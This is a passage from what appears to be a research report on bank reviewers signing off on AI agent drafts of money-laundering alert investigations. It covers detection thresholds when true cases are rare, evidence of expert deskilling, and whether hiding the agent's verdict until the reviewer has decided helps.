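Signal detection theory explains how people can miss more true cases without becoming worse at the task. Suppose a reviewer mentally scores each alert for how suspicious it looks. Innocent alerts average 0 and true cases average higher, but the two groups overlap, so some honest cafés look more suspicious than some criminal ones. The distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations (a measure of spread), is called d′, or "d-prime", and represents the reviewer's ability to tell the groups apart.

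The reviewer also needs a threshold, the score above which they escalate. A lower threshold catches more suspicious cases but also sends more innocent ones to a senior investigator. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the threshold with the lowest total cost is:

threshold = d′/2 + ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)] / d′

Here p is the prevalence, F is the cost of a needless escalation, M is the cost of a miss, and ln is the natural logarithm.

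If both mistakes are equally serious, the best threshold for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 is 1 when half the alerts are suspicious, because the logarithm is zero and the threshold falls halfway between the two averages. Suspicious cases average 2, and the reviewer misses the 16% or so that score below 1. When only 2% of alerts are suspicious, there are 49 innocent alerts for every suspicious one. The logarithm of 49 is about 3.9, which raises the threshold to 2.95. This is well above the average suspicious case, so the reviewer misses 83%.

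This reviewer is making the fewest mistakes possible. If 200 of 10,000 alerts are suspicious, the higher threshold leads to about 180 mistakes. Keeping the threshold at 1 would lead to about 1,590, nearly all of them needless escalations.

Equal costs are unrealistic, though, because missing a launderer normally does more harm than wasting an hour. The table shows how the best threshold changes with prevalence and costs when d′ is 2.

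| Suspicious alerts | Cost of a miss, in needless escalations | Threshold | Suspicious cases missed | Innocent cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1 | 2.95 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 2 | 2.60 | 73% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 10 | 1.79 | 42% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless escalation, the reviewer should miss 42% rather than 83%. But reviewers respond to the consequences for themselves, which may differ from those for the bank. Suppose a quota makes each escalation five times as bad for the reviewer, because the extra work puts them behind. A miss is then only twice as bad for them as an escalation, and the share missed rises from 42% to 73%. If falling behind worries them more than a miss that nobody is likely to discover, their threshold for escalating rises further. If a miss were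 half as bad for them as an escalation, they would miss 90%.

Real people don't adjust this neatly, but they do respond to rewards. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards varied by target than when they were equal. Prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. A bank that praises correct escalations might therefore catch some of the cases its reviewers would otherwise miss, but probably not all.

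The radiologists' results only partly fit the theory. They raised more false alarms in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), as expected if they had lowered their threshold, though the difference could be chance. The error rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so their ability may also have differed. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, calls the moving threshold an important part of the prevalence effect but not all of it. A moving threshold may also explain the null result from Gur's laboratory, which measured accuracy in a way that a change of threshold alone would not affect. A later analysis of the same data found signs that the threshold had moved.

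Some of the vigilance decrement may have the same cause. Many experiments found that watchers became more reluctant to report a signal over time, but no less able to detect one. The National Academies suggest that people may gradually learn how rare the signals are. But a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, which *The vigilance decrement* summarizes, found that the ability to detect signals also declined in the vast majority of them.

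### How rare are true cases among bank alerts?

People in the industry often say that 90% to 95% of alerts are false positives, but official figures are scarce. FinCEN has said that it lacked enough information to estimate the burden of reviewing alerts and turning them into cases, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN underestimates time required to file suspicious activity report*. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), by a financial crime researcher who used to work at HSBC, is the most careful attempt to collect the available numbers. It estimates that about 70% to 95% of alerts are false positives and that 2% to 10% lead to a SAR.

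These ranges come from consultancies' publications and 63 interviews, not from a count of alerts. They also don't show how much rates differ between types of business. In a survey by the consultancy EY, about 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a report, compared with 5% for corporate customers, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. Two of Redhead's interviewees had seen rates of 20% to 30%.

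The enforcement records partly support the 2% to 10% range. The look-back at U.S. Bank produced one SAR for about every 11 alerts, or 9%, and the consultant estimated one for every 29 alerts the bank had suppressed, or 3.4%. Both figures describe alerts that one troubled bank had failed to raise, so they do not measure the SAR rate in normal work.

A more basic problem with the false-positive rate is that banks calculate it from their analysts' decisions. An alert counts as false if the analyst finds nothing unusual or suspicious. If the analyst wrongly closes the café alert, the bank records another false positive, and a team that closed every alert would report a rate of 100%. An investigation specialist told Redhead that a fraud victim will ring the bank but "launderers don't leave a calling card".

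A SAR does not prove a crime either, and some banks file them to avoid criticism. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2017 that only about 10% of such reports were likely to have immediate investigative value. If that held for reports that start with an alert, between 0.2% and 1% of alerts would lead to something the police could use straight away. Prevalence therefore depends on whether the reviewer is looking for activity the bank must report or for crimes that somebody will investigate. Either way, suspicious alerts are usually much rarer than the 50% common in laboratory experiments, and in some businesses as rare as cancer in a screening clinic.

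### A better agent makes its mistakes rarer

When an agent drafts the case, the reviewer is also looking for wrong drafts, which can be much rarer than suspicious alerts. In the earlier example, the agent received 10,000 alerts, of which 200 were suspicious, and proposed closing 50 of those 200. If it escalated no innocent customers, the reviewer would receive 9,850 drafts that proposed closing the alert. About 0.5% of these drafts would be wrong, whereas 2% of the original alerts were suspicious.

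If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless escalation, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who uses the best threshold catches 31% of wrong closures. That is below the 40% that reviewers needed to match analysts working by hand, and it leaves about 34 of the 50 wrong closures uncorrected.

Now suppose the supplier improves the agent so that it misses only 5% of suspicious alerts. That leaves ten wrong closures, about one in every 980 drafts. The reviewer's catch rate falls to 10%, so the reviewer corrects one and misses nine. The bank is much better off, since the remaining misses fall from 34 to nine, but the sign-off now contributes almost nothing.

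This assumes that the remaining mistakes are as easy to recognize as before. They may be harder to recognize, because an improved agent will probably stop making the obvious ones first. If d′ fell to 1 for the original 50 wrong closures, an ideal reviewer with the same costs would catch fewer than 1% of them. Reviewing many correct drafts also builds trust in the agent, which could lower the catch rate further. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that "our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error".

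Reviewers could have the opposite problem with drafts that propose escalation, if most of those drafts are right. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment with simulated baggage in which 98% of the bags contained a target. People lowered their threshold for reporting a target and raised more false alarms. A reviewer of mostly correct escalations might likewise approve the needless ones, though a senior investigator would probably catch those.

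### From pictures to case files

No published study seems to have measured the prevalence effect among people reviewing money-laundering alerts. The closest evidence comes from the radiologists, experts who work at their own pace on images that stay in view. But they search a picture for something visible, while a bank reviewer reads records and decides whether an explanation makes sense. The café's transfers, for example, are easy to see but hard to interpret. The threshold arithmetic applies to any uncertain choice between two answers, including the bank reviewer's. The tendency to stop looking early may carry over less well, particularly if the bank has a checklist of records to open.

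Another objection is that rarity sometimes makes people more suspicious. In *Prevalence induced concept change* (Levari et al., 2018), people looked at colored dots and said which were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to count as blue some dots they had previously excluded. A reviewer who reacted this way would start escalating cafés whose deposits once seemed ordinary.

Whether people miss more when true cases are rare seems to depend on feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked about 100 people to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of the displays. They were told after each answer whether they were right, and they missed more Ts when Ts were rare. A similar group without feedback missed no more when Ts were rare but raised more false alarms. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates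 the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, also found that feedback changes the effect of prevalence.

Bank reviewers get little feedback, which might lead them to escalate too much if they didn't know that true cases are rare. Feedback matters partly because it tells people how rare the targets are, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), a study of people who examine blood cells, but people can also learn this in other ways. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment got no feedback but saw a notice of how common targets would be, and they still missed more of the rare ones. Anyone who works on alerts soon hears that most are false. Reviewers are also more likely to hear about their needless escalations than their wrong closures, which should make them more reluctant to escalate.

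### Breaks, rotation and mixed queues

Short breaks help people who watch for brief signals. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. Breaks cost little and may help tired reviewers too, but there is little reason to expect them to cure the prevalence effect.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other remedies in the laboratory, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. A bank could create such bursts by planting test cases. Since forcing people to slow down did not help, giving reviewers more time may not be enough to make them find rare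 cases, though a proper check requires it.

Leigh Coney, a consultant, recommends rotating AI reviews among teams and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes, according to American Banker. The article reports no test of either idea. Rotation might work better if it gave reviewers a period with many true cases. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of alerts raised by bank staff, rather than software, lead to a report. Reviewers could spend part of each week on these staff-raised alerts and hear how the cases turned out. The carry-over among airport screeners and older vigilance experiments, in which people who had practiced with frequent signals did better afterward, suggest that this could help. Nobody seems to have tried it with alert reviewers, so a bank would have to check whether the benefit lasts beyond the day of the rotation.

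Mixing different kinds of alert in one queue may not help reviewers catch the rare ones. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes earlier studies in which people looked for a common target and a rare one at the same time and still missed the rare one more often. In *How did I miss that?*, a laboratory study of why radiologists overlook unexpected findings, people looked for specific objects and for anything in a broad category. When the category targets made up a fifth of all targets, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific ones. They missed more of the category targets even when both were equally common, so rarity explains only part of the gap.

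People can miss far more targets of a kind that almost never appears. Players of an airport baggage screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A bank reviewer could similarly become good at spotting structuring, which is common, and still miss signs of human trafficking in the same queue. If an agent misplaces digits every day but produces a false story about a festival only twice a year, a reviewer could also learn to catch the digits and still miss the story. A bank would need to measure the catch rate separately for each kind of mistake, because an average would mostly reflect the common ones.

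## Do investigators lose skill when agents draft the investigations?

To find the mistake in the café draft, a reviewer needs time, a reason to look, and enough skill to investigate the café without help. Banks only began using agents in 2025, so most reviewers probably learned that skill by working alerts themselves. They may get worse at it as agents take over the work, and the people who replace them may never learn it.

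In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators in automated factories and power plants lose skill. She pointed out that automation leaves them with two tasks, watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and that both require a good understanding of the process. But people build that knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works, and they find it harder to recall when they rarely use it. Even experienced operators lose skill after enough time spent watching. They then have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running.

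A bank reviewer has an easier job than a plant operator in some ways, because taking ten minutes to look something up won't cause an accident. But Bainbridge also reported a concern that applies directly to banks. The people watching the automated plants of the time had once run them by hand, and later generations of operators could not be expected to have the same skills. A refresher course may help somebody who used to investigate alerts, but a reviewer who has only ever seen finished drafts never learned the skill in the first place.

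### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021, the centers introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The tool was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations before and after it arrived.

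Before their centers introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterward, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, so there was no sign that the centers found more growths with the tool than before they had it.

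The doctors' unassisted detection rate fell by about a fifth. If a bank reviewer's catch rate fell by the same proportion, the reviewer with 60 drafts a day in the earlier example would drop from 47% to 37%, which is below the 40% needed to match analysts working by hand.

The study has serious weaknesses, though. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the centers introduced the AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. The number of colonoscopies rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the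 centers take more patients from the waiting list and may also have changed the mix of patients. Detection rates fell most at the two centers where they had started highest, as one would expect if those centers had started with an unusually good three months.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the results more favorably in a letter published under the study's title. They argue that doctors may practice less of what the tool does well and pay more attention to other things, such as checking that the camera sees the whole bowel lining. This shift becomes unsafe when the tool is missing or wrong and nobody has kept up the older skill. In a reply published with the letter, three members of the study team called their work "hypothesis-generating".

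A newer study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used it. Their rate afterward was 36.3%, which was no better than their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

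The Norwegian study can't rule out a modest loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would make it more like a habit than a lost skill.

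Bank reviewers are in the same position as the Polish doctors, because they work with the agent every day. If the problem is mostly habit, though, regular time away from the agent might fix it. There is little evidence for either view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

### An accounting firm that forgot how to do the work

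Accounting is closer to bank compliance, since both involve applying complicated rules to a client's records. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, based on 25 interviews with its staff and outside specialists. For seven years, the firm used software that calculated the depreciation of clients' assets, such as buildings and machines, and prepared the tax reports.

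The software worked so well that the accountants stopped checking its reports before sending them to the tax office, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office asked about an unclear item, one accountant pasted in the answer the software suggested. The accountants also rarely looked at the software's explanations of its calculations. A bank can't assume that reviewers will read an agent's log just because it is there.

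In 2015, the firm switched to a general accounting system without these functions. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had allocated the differences between depreciation for accounting and for tax. The old software had done this automatically, and one accountant said they "didn't even know" it was something they should do. Similarly, a bank reviewer who has never traced a customer's money through a second account may not notice when an agent's draft omits that step.

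The firm had both kinds of skill problem. One accountant with 15 years at the firm used to know the work but had become unsure of it. Two others joined around the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points. Only one employee was responsible for keeping up with the rules, and that person left soon after the switch. Managers then made training compulsory, ran workshops on example cases and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

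This evidence comes from one firm and relies on people's memories rather than tests of skill. The software also seldom made mistakes, so the loss of skill did the firm little harm until it changed systems. A bank whose agent makes mistakes would suffer sooner, but it might never learn that cases had been wrongly closed.

### Programmers who let AI write the code

The best experiment on learning comes from software. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a code library that was new to them. A random half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

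The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned. This is worrying for banks because finding errors is the skill a reviewer needs most. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on its fellowship program, so a wish to sell AI can't explain a result that is unfavorable to it.

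How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. If the pattern is real, a reviewer will learn from a case the agent investigated by asking why it concluded that the café's money went to a supplier, but not by just clicking "approve".

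The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show what happens over a year. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, cites a ten-week experiment with 32 students in which those who relied more on AI learned less, though weaker students may have relied on it more. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. The results may differ because the colonoscopy tool points out something for the trainee to examine, while a coding assistant can finish the job. An agent that drafts a whole case is more like the coding assistant.

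### What a reviewer no longer practices

An investigator's skill is really several skills, and an agent draft affects them differently.

| Skill | An analyst working by hand | A reviewer with a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Forming rival explanations | Asks what could account for ten cash deposits | Starts with the festival story |
| Following counterparties | Finds out who received the money and where it went next | Reads the agent's account of the recipients |
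| Judging a customer's story | Compares what the café told the bank with its records | Reads the agent's comparison |
| Writing the reasoning | Puts the case into words and may notice a gap | Edits or approves finished text |

The skills investigators lose most easily are following counterparties and writing, because they can approve a draft without doing either. A reviewer who checks the draft properly still has to consider other explanations and judge the customer's story, but does so after reading the agent's answer. Thinking of an explanation from scratch is harder than deciding whether a given one sounds reasonable, and reviewers need to be able to think of their own to catch a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts.

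Checking a draft properly gives the reviewer practice at investigating. The reviewer with 60 drafts a day checks about 35 of them, which ought to maintain most of these skills. At 450 drafts a day, the reviewer checks none and so gets no practice. A high target therefore lets mistakes through and later leaves the bank with reviewers who would miss them even if they had time to check.

### Where senior investigators come from

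A bank can hire senior investigators from other banks or the police, or it can promote its own people, most obviously the analysts who review first-level alerts. An analyst working by hand at ten minutes per alert reviews 45 in a 450-minute day. If 2% are suspicious, the analyst sees about one suspicious case a day, or roughly 200 a year, and learns from thousands of innocent ones what an ordinary café's account looks like.

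Agents could interrupt this training if the bank hires fewer junior analysts, or if those it does hire learn less from reading drafts than their predecessors did from investigating. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* calls this the "skill pipeline problem" in software, where companies still want senior developers but have less use for the junior jobs that train them. A bank could try to hire analysts whom another bank has trained, but that stops working if every bank does it.

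Managers may not see the shortage coming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that companies' data is far better at showing how people use existing skills than how they form new ones. It argues that the usual data would not reveal whether AI was eroding learning on a large scale, but doesn't claim that this is known to be happening. A bank full of experienced reviewers could report excellent results for years while nobody was learning to replace them.

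McKinsey expects analysts with "deep domain knowledge" to instruct the agents and review their output. It recommends coaching them in the skills needed to oversee agents, such as prompting, but it doesn't explain how future analysts would gain that domain knowledge.

### Less copying, harder cases

The strongest reason to doubt that investigators will lose skill is that much first-level work teaches very little. Repeatedly copying account numbers into forms doesn't make anyone a better investigator. McKinsey says compliance teams waste a lot of time on manual tasks, and cites an Interpol estimate that the financial industry detects only about 2% of criminal money flows. If an agent collected the records, a junior analyst could work on several difficult cases in the time it used to take to assemble one.

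*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do, and 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond their reach. These are self-reports, and developers who can do new work with AI may still be unable to tell when the AI has done it wrong.

Whether investigators benefit depends on what the bank does with the time automation saves. An employee at the accounting firm thought automation would leave more time to understand the subject in depth, but the accountants used the time for other tasks, and one recalled tuning out during the training sessions. Juniors moved straight to hard cases would also no longer have easy ones to learn from. Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

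Some lost skills don't matter. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of handwriting, which people need less now that they type. Losing investigative skill might not matter either if agents became so reliable that banks no longer needed anyone to catch their mistakes. But a bank that relies on human sign-off as its safeguard needs people who can still investigate.

### Practice without the agent

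Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose scheduled periods when doctors work with the AI off, and separate audits of their performance with and without it. They present no test of the idea, but a bank could try it by giving reviewers a few alerts with no draft. Two a day, at ten minutes each, would take less than 5% of a 450-minute day.

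Two random alerts a day would give a reviewer poor practice, however, because with 2% of alerts suspicious, a suspicious one would appear only about every five weeks. Old cases would be better, particularly ones that led to a SAR or that an analyst wrongly closed. The reviewer should then hear what the senior investigator found. Old cases can't prepare anyone for a method that criminals have not used yet. For the same problem in industrial plants, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than set responses. In the café case, the reviewer could write down two explanations for the deposits and work out which record would tell them apart.

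Twenty minutes a day might maintain an experienced investigator's skills, but is unlikely to build them. New analysts probably need to work by hand for some time before they get an agent, though none of these studies shows how long.

Unassisted cases could also help a bank decide whom to promote, because two people can produce the same work with AI when only one has learned anything. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) compared 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice site that doesn't restrict AI with the entrants to supervised contests that ban it. The results were consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI to add to their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice. A bank could similarly ask reviewers to investigate several cases without AI before making them senior investigators.

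Rotation would help if it took reviewers to a different kind of work. During a few weeks with the senior investigators, they would practice following money and have an expert criticize their reasoning, though this would take some of the experts' time. Moving between teams that all review agent drafts would not give them that experience. Rotation also protects a bank from the accounting firm's mistake of leaving the expertise with one person who could resign.

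Investigators may welcome practice on unassisted cases. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. But a bank would have to lower its target to make time for practice. If the reviewer with 60 drafts a day spends 20 minutes on unassisted cases and the target stays the same, about two more drafts will go through unchecked each day.

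## Does hiding the agent's verdict until the human has decided help?

Investigating a few alerts without the agent's draft keeps a reviewer in practice and prevents the agent's account from influencing their judgment. A bank could extend this to its live alerts by hiding the agent's conclusion until the reviewer has reached their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies for rubber-stamping, but the experimental evidence for it is weaker than that suggests.

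### Four designs

The strictest design is a fully independent review, in which the agent and the reviewer investigate the café alert without seeing each other's work and another person settles any disagreement. Breast screening programs typically work this way, with two radiologists reading each mammogram independently, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. The agent's false story and omissions can't mislead the reviewer, but the bank has to pay for a full manual investigation. The design also doesn't catch mistakes that both make. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye screening, points out that a third reader can correct an AI's error only if the other human readers don't share it.

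A less demanding option is to show the reviewer the records the agent collected, but not its narrative, risk rating or proposed disposition. This resembles "evaluative AI", which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups with designs that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. It stops reviewers from anchoring on the agent's verdict, but they may still overlook records the agent never opened, such as the owner's second account.

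The agent's selection and ordering of evidence can also reveal its verdict. If it puts the ten deposits next to a festival program and supplier invoices, and leaves the same-day transfers to the last page, the reviewer can guess its verdict without seeing a recommendation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, wrong AI suggestions misled people whether they came as labels, written reasoning or highlighted text. A bank could limit this influence by making the agent present the same list of records, in the same order, for every alert of a given type.

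In the third design, the reviewer enters a disposition, which the software saves before showing the agent's draft. The reviewer can then keep that disposition or change it. The draft can't influence the first judgment, and the bank gets a record of what the reviewer thought without help. But a reviewer in a hurry could enter "close" for every alert and then accept whatever the agent proposes.

Finally, a bank could review a random share of alerts blind, perhaps one in ten, and handle the rest as usual. This would show the bank how often people and the agent disagree, but it probably wouldn't make reviewers more careful with the other alerts, because they would know which ones came with a draft. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested a more selective approach, adapting the workflow to how likely the person and the AI each were to be right. This approach produced the best team performance of the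 designs tested, but was more complex and mentally demanding. A bank could similarly choose alerts with many counterparties for blind review, though it would still need a random sample to estimate the agent's overall error rate.

### Meals and X-rays

The best-known experiment is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting advice. Depending on the design, they had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds for the AI, or click a button to see its suggestion.

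On questions the AI got wrong, people working without it named the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion and explanation at once and 27% for those using the forcing designs. People followed the wrong advice 64% of the time when they saw it at once and 48% with forcing. Forcing helped, but people still did much worse on these questions than those without the AI, and a 27% catch rate is below the 40% that bank reviewers needed in the earlier example.

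The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay. Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. People found the forcing designs more complex, and when the advice was wrong, they tended to do best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least.

Those participants were lay people looking at food. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists on 40 X-rays of dogs. The radiologists had to say which of 33 findings were present in each X-ray. Eleven saw the AI's assessment immediately, and eight saw it after giving a provisional answer.

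The radiologists who saw the AI immediately accepted 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who decided first. The gap came mostly from less serious findings, and for critical ones it was only two points. On the findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, the results were:

| | AI shown at once | AI shown after deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
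| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

With so few radiologists, differences this small could be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first made the radiologists more willing to disagree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well they separated right advice from wrong, was about 2.1 when they saw the AI's advice at once and 2.0 when they decided first.

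*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same pattern in an experiment on how to present AI advice, though it did not vary who decided first. One interface raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 68% to 77%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 44% to 35%. More skepticism could still be useful at a bank, but telling reviewers to escalate when in doubt might achieve that more cheaply.

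Radiologists spent almost the same average time per image whether they saw the AI at once (191 seconds) or later (189 seconds). But those who decided first rated the AI lower. They called it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group, and gave it 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2.

### After the reveal

A reviewer who has correctly decided to escalate the café may back down after reading the agent's festival story. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) that people often back down like this. They asked 150 people to rate defendants' guilt as low, medium or high based on witness testimony. In the last of three cases, a fictitious AI contradicted the testimony.

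Of the 74 people who judged that case before seeing the AI's verdict, 49 (66%) got it right. After they saw the AI's wrong verdict, only 32 (43%) did, so at least 17 people had switched away from a correct answer. The group that saw the AI's verdict first scored 34% after confirming or changing it, which was not significantly lower than 43%. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had the same result. Judging first gave people better initial answers, but they lost nearly all of that advantage after seeing the wrong advice.

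Only ten of the 74 people in the group adopted the AI's verdict outright, and another 32 settled on "medium". At a bank, a compromise like raising the café's risk rating would leave the crime unreported.

By contrast, Fogliato's radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's assessment, including about 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. The AI was more accurate overall than they were, so they probably kept many wrong answers they could have corrected. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to reopen work they have just finished.

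Less confident people seem more likely to give up their own answer. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so confident people were less likely to switch even when they should have. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that people who were less sure of their answer to a moral dilemma were more likely to reverse it after reading a language model's counterargument. A junior analyst with a correct but hesitant suspicion about the café may therefore be more likely to drop it than a confident colleague would be.

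When an AI agrees with people's first decision, they hardly look at its reasons. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether students would drop out of university, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the AI's own 73%. But they spent about 46% less time on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first, and in 45% of all cases they spent less than five seconds on it.

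To test attention, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer. The AI agreed with everyone who saw that explanation, and 87% of them missed the instruction. The researchers concede that they hid it too well. Still, if a reviewer and the agent both decide to close the café alert, the reviewer is unlikely to find the contrary evidence in the draft afterward.

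Agudo and colleagues suggest giving a third party the final decision. The bank could send every case where the reviewer's first answer conflicts with the agent's verdict to a senior investigator, so that a reviewer who was right at first could not back down alone. This would take more of the senior investigators' time, and they could also believe the festival story. They should see both arguments without knowing which one came from the agent.

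### Experiments with language models

The AI tools in the 2021 and 2022 experiments gave short answers or scores. Newer studies, which use language models that can discuss a case, give less reason to think that order matters. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomized trial in which 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Those who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who worked alone first scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer and 82% afterward. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant.

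The doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points. After the other group saw the advice, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so doctors who followed it usually gained. The researchers did not insert errors into its advice, so the trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

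The doctors didn't share the earlier participants' dislike of deciding first. Nearly all enjoyed using the tool in either order, though people who volunteer for such a trial probably already like AI. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the doctors decided first and 631 when they used the tool first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure raised the time for deciding first to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant.

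The trial also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyze each case independently, but in the group where doctors decided first, it received their answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A bank should therefore save the agent's draft before the reviewer enters an answer. Otherwise the agent might just agree with the reviewer, and the bank would count that as a second opinion.

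Deciding first may become a disadvantage under time pressure. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents of mixed reliability and asked them to write a reasoned decision about a local problem. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and when they could use a GPT-4o chatbot varied. The table shows their average essay scores, which mainly reflect the number of valid arguments.

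| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
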